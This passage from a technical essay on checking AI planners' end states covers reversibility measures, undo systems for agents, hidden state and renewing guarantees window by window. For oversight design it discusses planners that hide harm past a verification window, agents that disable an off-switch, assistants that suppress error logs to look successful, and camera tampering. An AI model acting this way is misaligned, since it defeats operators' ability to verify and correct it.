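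The named party matters because most of the formal definitions below are based on what the planner itself could undo, and operators may switch the planner off when the window closes. Suppose the planner has changed 4,000 control settings and holds the only record of the old ones. It could restore them in a minute, but the staff might need months. A judge should therefore base the calculation on the skills and knowledge of the people who will be there on day 31.

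An effect can also be reversible but take extra work to undo. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot puts a white block on a blue area where it must place another block in its next task. It can move the white block again, but this takes an extra step. For a judge, a repair that requires more resources than the operators have is no better than an impossible one.

### Keeping a way home

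Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned the idea into a condition on policies. An environment is *ergodic* if some policy leads from any state to any other, so a system can eventually recover from every mistake. Most physical systems aren't ergodic. A helicopter that has crashed, for example, can't repair itself. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call a policy *δ-safe* if there is a return policy such that

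> probability of getting back to the home state after a recall at time T ≥ δ

The recall time T can be random or fixed, so it can be set to the end of a verified window. A stricter version requires the system to return home within a set number of steps.

The probability covers uncertainty about the world model as well as chance, and a single return policy has to work despite that uncertainty. Suppose an operator has two old backups of a database, one of them corrupt, and restoring either destroys the other. One backup would certainly work, but an operator who can't tell them apart has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing it.

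Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Moldovan and Abbeel instead impose a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them, so it could get trapped.

| Required probability of return | Information gained about the terrain |
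|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without the requirement that it be able to return, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even under the strictest of these settings, it learned more than twice as much as it did without the requirement, so being able to return can help with the task itself. When the required probability of return was 100 per cent, safe exploration was no longer possible.

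This method needs a description of the possible worlds. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) instead let the agent learn the way back from experience. They train one policy to do the task and a second, the *reset policy*, to return to the start. Before each action, the system estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is below a chosen limit, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.

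In a small grid world, raising this limit from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets of the environment by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, the agent eventually did as well as an ordinary learner while needing half as many manual resets.

The estimate is not a proof, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

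### Counting the states a plan puts out of reach

A simple test of reversibility also fails to distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones, such as a broken egg from a burnt kitchen. If a task requires one irreversible step, the test gives the agent no further reason to avoid others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures how much becomes unreachable.

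Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In its simplest form, this is the highest probability with which any policy ever gets from x to y. Another version also gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. Let s be the present state and b a *baseline* state for comparison, such as the start. The *relative reachability* penalty is

> d(s; b) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

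where the sum covers all n states y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

Suppose a robot can stand in one of two positions near a vase that is either intact or broken, which gives four states. At the start the vase is intact and the robot can reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5.

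Now suppose the robot instead starts a timer that nobody can stop and that will break the vase after the window. The vase is still intact when the window ends. If the model includes only the robot's position and the condition of the vase, all four states are still reachable in the model, so the penalty is 0.

If the designer adds the timer, the model has six states, because in each of the two positions the vase can be intact with no timer running, intact with the timer running, or broken. At the end of the window, the robot can't return to the two states with an intact vase and no timer running. If it still has time to change position before the timer goes off, the penalty is 2/6, or about 0.33, and a rule that accepts only a penalty of 0 would reject the plan. The formula is the same with or without the timer, so the verdict depends on whether the model includes it. The next section explains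 why it might not.

The measure also adds little penalty for repeated damage. If there are several vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second removes half of the rest and raises the penalty to 0.75, while breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which requires somebody to supply the weights.

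### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of baseline decides which changes count as the agent's doing. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

| Baseline | Compares the present with | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing since the start | The agent undoes its own good work |
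| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | The penalty misses delayed effects unless the designer adds a simulation |

The fault of the starting-state baseline is called *interference*. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty and this baseline took it off the belt.

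The inaction baseline's flaw is that it can lead to *offsetting*. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A planner with this flaw might repair a pump during the window and break it again before the final check.

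Stepwise inaction avoids both faults but can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. Designers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which use the world model to simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. Designers compare a rollout that starts after the agent's action with one in which the agent skips that action.

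A rollout can reveal the timer if the model includes it, but it brings back the problem of choosing a horizon. Comparing the two simulations at one later step misses effects that come after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare all later steps, with a weight that is multiplied by a factor γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, a change that appears 500 steps later has less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

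Rollouts can also remove the agent's reason to clean up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open a door to leave the house. Wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing with inaction since the start gives the agent a reason to close it, but can also bring back offsetting. The paper suggests rewarding the agent for every state in which its task remains done, so that it loses reward if it undoes its own work.

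Even "doing nothing" can be a bad baseline. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty doesn't count coffee that the agent spills.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of kind i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

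> R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Five random reward functions were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more of almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage doing so. In five grid worlds, the full method passed every test, while a version that counted only losses disabled the switch.

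A version without rollouts also failed this test, because the shutdown came one step too late for the comparison. Suppose the only extra reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, as in the experiments. Disabling the switch is then worth 250 in total. Doing nothing for one more step is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 instead of 250.

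A judge can apply this idea at the end of a window by checking that the staff's ability to pursue their goals hasn't shrunk and that the planner's hasn't grown. The second check could expose the hidden login at the pumping station, which takes nothing away from the staff.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the reason people care about the end state, which is that they may want to do something else afterwards. When the agent finishes its task in state s, it earns an additional reward of

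> β × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, β is the importance of future tasks, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to complete task i from s. Requiring a return to the start is the special case in which the only future task is to restore the starting state.

This reward alone also causes interference, because the agent would take the sushi to keep it for future tasks. The paper therefore adds a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. The agent gets full credit for a future task if it could complete the task at least as quickly as it could have from that baseline. The proof that this removes the incentive to interfere applies only to deterministic environments.

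The table gives the average number of harmful acts per episode. In the coin game, the agent can reach coins faster by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Traps boxes in the coin game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
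| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory when the coin game had three boxes instead of two. The neural network could handle that version, but the agent trapped about one box per episode. These environments are tiny, so the results show which incentives each formula creates, but not whether anyone could calculate the formula for a power station.

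For the reservoir, operators only need to consider the one future task that matters, which is supplying the town for ten dry days. Requiring every plan to leave that task achievable gives the same minimum of 50 units as the terminal condition. They should make this a hard requirement too, rather than a penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but even a low rate allows a single irreversible one.

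### Undo for software agents

Software is easier to restore than a vase because operators can copy it. They have several methods:

- A *snapshot* is a saved copy of files or of a whole machine, which they can put back later.
- A *compensating action* counteracts an earlier one, for example by cancelling a booking.
- A *transaction* groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do.
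- *Staged release* holds back messages, payments and other outward effects until a check has passed.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems of this kind. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS saves the state before each transaction, and a separate undo agent keeps a list of the executed actions so it can reverse them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory together with its environment, but lets the agent keep information from its failed attempts.

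*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines transactions with staged release. The system lets an agent change a private copy of its files and queues outgoing messages. When the task ends, it checks the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message may leak the key.

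Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and without protection, agents carried out forbidden effects in all of them. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Undoing the private changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, but they tested rollback on only five fixed sequences of actions, so this is better evidence that rollback is fast than that it is reliable. They also state that an outward effect is not ordinarily recoverable after release.

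Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party doing the restoring must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Their experiments show how an undo can fail even when a saved copy exists:

- An agent edited a file, and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A merge of the different versions removed only the agent's edit.
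- When both had edited the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person.
- An agent created a database table, and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row.
- The documented undo for a step in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress.

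In the database test, comparing the restored state with the starting state would show a perfect recovery even if the undo had erased other people's later work. Anyone testing an undo should therefore also check that it preserves this work. There is more of it to lose when the window is longer.

Few agents can undo their actions, even imperfectly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined and that rollback of external effects is rarer still.

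### What nobody can restore

Restoring a system from a snapshot doesn't make people forget what they have read. If an agent publishes a customer's medical record, deleting the page limits further harm but doesn't make the record private again. Restoring a snapshot also can't reverse a death or bring back customers who have lost trust in a company. Those customers may return after years or never.

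Reversing the end state also doesn't recover lost time. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the time an agent has used as unrecoverable and leaves it out of decisions about what to roll back. Anyone judging a time-bounded guarantee has to account for that time, because the deadline for preventing harm doesn't move. Even if the reservoir refills on day 21, the town has still gone ten days without water.

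Payment may make up for some of these losses. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish such compensation from restoration. They require a known, limited cost and a result that the party responsible for the recovery accepts. That party may not be the one who was harmed, so a judge should also ask whether the injured party would accept the result. A customer may accept a refund for a late delivery, but probably not for a leaked medical record.

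### When the work itself is irreversible

The main objection to requiring reversibility is that useful work often changes the world permanently. The reservoir planner, for example, can't take back water it has released. Under a strict reversibility rule, a planner could do little beyond drafts and simulations.

Waghmare and Sufi's data give an idea of how much this requirement would interrupt harmless work. They used records of harmless tasks to count how often their system would have stopped to ask a person for permission. It would ask about any action unless it classed the action as having no effect or being exactly restorable, and it would also ask about some outward actions after the agent had read data. Of 770 tasks that the agent had completed successfully, about 85 per cent would have been interrupted at least once. Only 115 of the 536 software tools in their catalogue are labelled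 "irreversible", but using one of them once is enough to interrupt a task. The labels are also uncertain. When one of the authors reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he agreed with about half and usually rated the others as harder to reverse.

The objection defeats a rule that forbids every irreversible act, but not the graded measures. In the box test, both routes to the goal involve an irreversible move. The agent whose objective covered only returning to the start pushed the box into the corner, since it could not return either way. The agent whose objective covered future tasks took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

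Operators can apply the same distinction by listing the irreversible effects the task requires and demanding that everything else be recoverable. The reservoir planner would have permission to release water but not to dismantle the outlet. The permission should also limit the total release, because small irreversible steps add up. Releasing 15 units on one day does little harm, but doing so for ten days in a row empties the reservoir.

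## Checking an end state that is only partly observed

Terminal sets, backup controllers and reversibility tests all rely on a description of the state a plan leaves the world in. Later harm can also depend on facts that the check doesn't measure or model, which make up the *hidden state*.

Suppose the car from the earlier examples is moving at 20 m/s and is 40 m from the wall. Braking at 5 m/s², it would stop in exactly 40 m, so it passes the terminal check. But its brakes have worn and can now deliver only 3 m/s². The car needs about 67 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s. The check used the right rule and the correct distance and speed, but its braking rate came from the design documents, and no sensor measured the actual rate.

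In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term *state aliasing* for a description that fails to distinguish two different situations. For example, a car with worn brakes produces the same readings as a car with good ones until somebody brakes hard. They add that a description can be adequate for the task but not for safety. A model can predict perfectly when a cruising car will arrive without tracking its braking rate.

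### Observability and detectability

Hard braking would expose the worn brakes, but some hidden states never affect the readings. Take a system with two quantities, x and z:

> dx/dt = −x, starting at x = 1
>
> dz/dt = 0.5z, starting at z = 0.001

A sensor measures x but not z, and the system becomes unsafe when z passes 1.

| Time | x (measured) | z (unmeasured) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 0.001 |
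| 10 s | 0.00005 | 0.15 |
| 13.8 s | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 20 s | practically 0 | 22 |

A guarantee with a 10-second window is correct here, and the reading at the end of the window looks excellent, but the system becomes unsafe 3.8 seconds later. A more precise sensor for x wouldn't help, because z has no influence on x.

A system is *observable* if its readings over some period are enough to work out its complete state. For a linear system with n variables, let A contain the coefficients in the equations for the rates of change, and let C pick out the measured quantity. The system is observable if the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent. Here C = (1, 0) and CA = (−1, 0), which is a multiple of C, so the system is not observable. If z also affected x, so that dx/dt = −x + z, then CA would be (−1, 1) and the system would be observable.

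Passing the test doesn't mean the warning comes in time. In the linked version, suppose the sensor can't register values below 0.05. The measured x falls below that level, then rises past it again at about 8.6 seconds as z grows. That leaves about 5 seconds before z reaches 1, which may or may not be enough for a backup to act.

*Detectability* is a weaker property. A system is detectable if every part of its state that can't be inferred from the readings decays on its own. If z shrank at 0.5 per second instead of growing, the sensor still couldn't reveal it, but less than a ten-thousandth of it would remain after 20 seconds. A judge can tolerate a hidden quantity that decays, provided it does no harm in the meantime, but a hidden quantity that grows or persists needs some other limit.

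### Hidden state left by AI plans

Nobody has such equations for a planner that writes software and reports to people. A judge can still ask whether each lasting effect of a plan changes any reading before the verified window ends, and whether the effect fades afterwards.

| Hidden state | Reading on the last day | If nobody intervenes | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | The planner's programs have stopped | It starts on its set date | A list of timers on every machine the planner could reach |
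| Copies and credentials | Normal logins and network traffic | They persist until they expire | Records from the service that issued the accounts and keys |
| Physical wear | Normal flow and pressure | It grows with use | Vibration measurements or an inspection of the part |
| What people now believe | A complete maintenance record | The belief persists until somebody checks | Asking the crew what they rely on, then inspecting it |

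Designers can set some of these effects to expire, but not wear or mistaken beliefs. If every password the planner creates expires after seven days, one that the auditors miss stops working within a week, though somebody could use it before then to create another way in. Useful programs that rely on these passwords also lose access unless a person extends it.

### How search selects plans with hidden costs

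A planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan is much more likely to pick one with an unusual hidden harm than a planner that picks at random, which would rarely do so.

Suppose 1,000 plans pass the check, and their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten of the plans then gain 3 points each by making a hidden variable worse, for example by skipping a service that no reading reflects. The expected top score is about 3.2 among the 990 ordinary plans and about 4.5 among the other ten, where it would be about 1.5 without the gain.

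Only 1 per cent of the plans shift a cost, but one of them comes out on top about 97 per cent of the time. Even if the gain were only 1 point, one of them would win about 15 per cent of the time. With the gain back at 3 points, a wider search increases the advantage:

| Plans compared | Plans that shift a cost | Best ordinary score | Best score with a shifted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
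| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

Real scores needn't be normal or independent, so the figures only illustrate the effect. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in planners that use learned world models, where search favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. They warn that a model whose stated confidence is accurate on average may still be overconfident about the plans the search selects. A judge who tests the model on randomly chosen plans can therefore miss the problem.

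### Eliciting latent knowledge

The planner's model may contain the facts that the judge is missing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train an AI system to report them. In their example, an AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. A prediction model predicts what the vault's camera will show for a given list of actions, and the system carries out the list whose predicted video people would rate best. Some lists include actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks perfect.

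To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow have represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a part that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

- A *direct translator* converts what the model has worked out into human terms.
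- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no such cases. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even fits the data better.

Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough planner may find a plan that fools every sensor. The researchers also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own control system.

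Even an honest reporter may have little information about what happens after the window. A model can predict a pump's readings up to day 30 without computing that the bearing will fail on day 40. A judge should therefore ask about both future harm and present facts, such as whether anyone serviced the bearing.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would be well on the way to a solution or to a clear sense of why the problem is hard. By 2026, researchers understood the difficulty better but had no general solution.

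Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse training in which people judge results they only partly see. In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the reader can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. If readers aren't suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide failures. In another example, readers are too suspicious of short logs, and the assistant learns to produce long ones that nobody wants.

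Lang and colleagues prove that only two errors are possible when a given state always produces the same observation. A policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. If training selects a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, people must overestimate it more than the best policy, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, or underestimate it less, which the paper calls *overjustification* because the policy gives up real value to look better.

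Knowing how readers interpret the log doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback can show how people would value the two cases separately.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general limit. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a training method that has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every optimal system predicts the verdict instead of answering honestly.

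The theorem proves that correct answers in training can't guarantee honesty elsewhere, not that such training will always fail. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal calculations. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such methods but offer no solution. They also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

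Experiments have had mixed results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports success in extracting secrets that researchers had trained into models, using methods that need no access to the models' internals. But each secret came from a single round of training, and the paper acknowledges that ordinary conversation might also have revealed it.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods for getting true answers from language models on tasks that people can't label. Some methods train on easier tasks with known answers, and others use no labels at all. In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell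 by more than 10 percentage points.

Another of their tests resembles the search for a hidden job in an end state. The methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were at least 99 per cent safe. The score is the probability of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Only one method, trained on labelled examples of an easier task, scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct labels. They also didn't test models that deliberately resist.

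*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. After training, people would ask it to answer as if to an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly to an evaluator absent from training, and Friedl and colleagues show that good behaviour in training can't guarantee that it will. For now, a judge can use a planner's answers as leads to investigate but shouldn't count them as measurements.

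### Requiring safety in every possible state

The judge can apply the terminal condition to the *belief set*, which contains every state consistent with the readings and the world model. A plan passes only if a single backup routine would keep the system safe whichever of these states it starts in. The same requirement applies to the return policies in the previous section.

If the car's braking rate could be anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², the car must keep 67 m clear ahead at 20 m/s. At 50 m from the wall, it may drive at no more than 17.3 m/s. Measuring the brakes recovers most of the speed lost to this uncertainty. If a hard braking test shows a rate of at least 4.8 m/s², the required distance at 20 m/s falls to about 42 m. A gentle test at 1 m/s² would not narrow the range, because worn brakes can deliver that too.

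Suppose the unmeasured z in the earlier system could start anywhere from 0 to 0.001. From any starting value above zero, z eventually passes 1, so no end state meets the condition unless the backup can reduce z without measuring it. The designer at least learns before deployment that the sensors are inadequate.

A less strict rule would require only that the end state is *probably* safe. Whether a plan passes then depends on how likely hidden harm was before the scan. Suppose a scan finds nine in ten hidden jobs. If 1 plan in 100 leaves a hidden job, a plan with a clean scan has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding one. But if the planner chose the plan by a search like the one above, the chance of a hidden job was 97 per cent before the scan and is still over 75 per cent after a clean result.

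### Independent measurements and waiting periods

A second sensor can greatly reduce the risk if it fails independently of the first. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two independent components that each fail at a rate of 1/n will both fail at a rate of 1/n². Two independent inspections that each miss 1 fault in 1,000 would together miss 1 in a million. But if both inspectors use the same incomplete list of machines, and 1 fault in 10,000 is on a machine missing from that list, they will together miss at least 100 times as many. A planner that searches for plans that pass both inspections will also tend to find plans whose faults both inspections miss.

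Separate measurements take work. If a planner has created 200 accounts and one is harmful, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The auditor would need to check 190 to have a 95 per cent chance.

Waiting before approving the end state can reveal a hidden state that grows over time. The operators switch off the planner at the end of the window, run the system themselves and approve the end state only if nothing goes wrong for, say, 15 days. This also exposes anything that worked only because the planner kept correcting it. The operators lose the planner's work during that time and need staff who can run the system without it.

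At the pumping station, a 15-day wait would reveal the skipped bearing service, but only when the pump seized on day 40. Waiting prevents harm only if a warning sign, such as rising vibration, appears before the failure, or if the operators can contain the damage. The wait also wouldn't reveal a job scheduled for day 90. A planner whose reward depends on approval has a reason to prefer plans whose harm comes after the wait, just as it does with a longer window.

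### Limiting what the planner can change

Operators can also reduce the number of hidden variables the planner can affect. A pumping planner may need to set valves and pump speeds, but not to create accounts, schedule jobs or write to the maintenance log. A computer's permission system can block those other actions, so nobody has to find their effects afterwards.

The limits also rule out useful work, such as automating a weekly report, and they don't block indirect effects. Permitted pump speeds can still wear out a bearing, and a planner that is allowed to send messages can still mislead the crew. Operators could restrict the planner's messages to a fixed form filled in from sensor data, but then it couldn't explain an unusual problem.

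Limits that block most of the routes may help less than expected. In the search example, if they remove nine of the ten plans that shift a cost, the remaining one still beats all the ordinary plans about 41 per cent of the time.

### Monitoring for errors in the model

Operators can compare the model's predictions with the readings and stop the planner when the two disagree. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a comparison revealed unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. They caution that detecting a problem does not ensure recovery in time.

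After half a second of full braking, the model predicts that the car with worn brakes will be moving at 17.5 m/s, but it is actually moving at 18.5 m/s. The monitor can correctly raise an alarm at once, but the car had already passed its point of no return when it began to brake. In the system with the unmeasured z, the prediction for x remains perfect, so no alarm ever sounds.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause either. According to Wang and colleagues, a mismatch can come from a change in the system, an outdated reading, an outside disturbance or a command that the machine never carried out. If operators assume the model is wrong and retrain it on a faulty record, they can make the model worse.

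The monitor's threshold determines how many false alarms the operators get. If sensor noise is normally distributed and the monitor takes one reading a minute, a threshold of 3 standard deviations produces about four false alarms a day. A threshold of 4 standard deviations produces about one every 11 days, but slow wear progresses further before the monitor detects it.

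## Renewing the guarantee from window to window

Operators who want more than one window of work from a planner have to extend its guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period and then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each proof then covers only a short time, and it can use measurements that nobody had when the planner started. One renewal has four steps:

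1. Measure the state of the world and list every state consistent with the readings.
2. Correct the world model wherever it mispredicted the last window.
3. Verify the next window from every state in which the present one may end.
4. If the proof is ready in time, let the planner continue. Otherwise, stop it or hand control to people or a backup controller.

Stopping abruptly can be dangerous, as in the earlier example of the half-moved hospital records, so operators need a way to hand over control at the end of every window, even when they expect to renew the guarantee.

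### Joining one window to the next

The proofs for two consecutive windows can both be correct and still allow a crash. Suppose the first proof shows that a car will end its window 11 m from a wall, moving at 9 to 11 m/s. The second shows that full braking at 5 m/s² stops the car in time if it starts 11 m from the wall at no more than 10 m/s. A car that enters the second window at 11 m/s needs 12.1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 3.3 m/s.

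Let Eᵢ be the set of states in which window i may end, and Sᵢ₊₁ the set of starting states that the next proof covers. The guarantee carries over only if

> Eᵢ lies entirely inside Sᵢ₊₁, for every i

If the system starts in S₁, the first proof guarantees that it stays safe and reaches E₁. If all of E₁ is inside S₂, the second proof applies from there, and so on for later windows. If even one state in E₁ is outside S₂, no proof covers what happens after the system reaches that state. Measuring the car's speed at the renewal would reveal the problem, but by then the car can no longer stop. The verifier therefore has to compare the two sets before it approves the first window.

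*Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) builds such chains for robots. A *funnel* is a set of states that surrounds a planned path and contains the robot throughout the manoeuvre, despite limited disturbances. Engineers compute a library of funnels in advance and record which can follow which. If a drone's motion doesn't depend on its location, they can shift a funnel to wherever the drone is, so only quantities such as speed and tilt have to match. For a task without an end, the paper recommends a library in which the robot can get from any funnel to any other through some sequence of funnels.

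The robot chooses a new funnel when its time in the current one is up, or earlier if it leaves the funnel or its sensors detect a new obstacle in the way. An operator can likewise renew or stop a planner before the scheduled date if measurements contradict the proof.

### Finishing before the window closes

If verification starts only when a window ends, the planner runs without a guarantee until the new proof is ready. Suppose the guarantee for a pumping station's planner lasts 30 days, verification takes 5 days and handing control to the staff takes 3. The staff need a verdict by the end of day 27 so that they can take over in time if verification fails, so it must start by the end of day 22. The proof has to cover every state the station could be in on day 30 under the planner's control. On day 27, the staff can also check that the station's measured state is among those the model predicted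 for that day. If it isn't, they have three days to take over.

The same deadline applies to vehicles on a much shorter timescale. According to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019), the safety calculation must finish before the next control decision, which is typically 10 to 100 milliseconds away.

Robot designers usually make the windows overlap. In *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020), a robot arm must find a new plan at a fixed interval, but each plan lasts longer than that interval and ends with braking. If the arm finds no safe new plan in time, it follows the old one to a stop. The part of the plan after the interval must be long enough for the arm to stop from its top speed. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) applies a similar rule to a passenger car and adds any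 brake delay to the length of the plan.

A car at 20 m/s needs 4 seconds to stop. If it makes a new plan every half second, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Back-to-back windows | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each proof | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Proofs that cover any one moment | 1 | 9 |
| If the next proof fails | The car needs a separately verified backup | The car brakes as the old plan specifies |

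Overlapping windows require more computation, but a failed renewal is no longer an emergency. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses the method for cars that can't see around corners. *SanDRA* (2025) uses it for a language model that makes driving decisions. Its fallback can end by switching to a cruise controller that has its own proof of safety, so the car doesn't have to stop on a motorway.

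### Harm that renewal comes too late to prevent

A renewal can prevent a harm only if it comes before the point of no return. In the earlier example of the skipped bearing service, the staff had to order a new bearing by day 18, so a renewal on day 30 is too late. If the service was due on day 5 and the operators renew every 10 days, the check on day 10 can catch the problem, provided somebody inspects the bearing. In general, to be sure of preventing the harm, operators who renew every r days and need δ days to respond must be able to detect the danger at least r + δ days before the point of no return.

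Shorter windows therefore help with harms that build up slowly, but not with a single irreversible act, such as publishing a harmful software package, because the planner can complete it between any two renewals.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose every one-hour window has a one in a million chance of ending in catastrophe, given that the earlier windows were safe. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

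> 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0087

or about 0.9 per cent. For small risks, multiplying the number of windows by the risk per window gives nearly the same answer. An operator who accepts one catastrophe per thousand years can allow only 0.001/8,760, or about 1.1 in ten million, per hour. With one-day windows, the same target allows about 2.7 in a million per window. Shortening the window makes each proof easier, but each must then establish a smaller risk.

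A window's risk must include the chance of passing a point of no return in that window, even if the accident happens later. Otherwise, harm that the planner sets in motion in window 3 but that occurs in window 5 may not count against the plan for either window.

### When every window shares the same error

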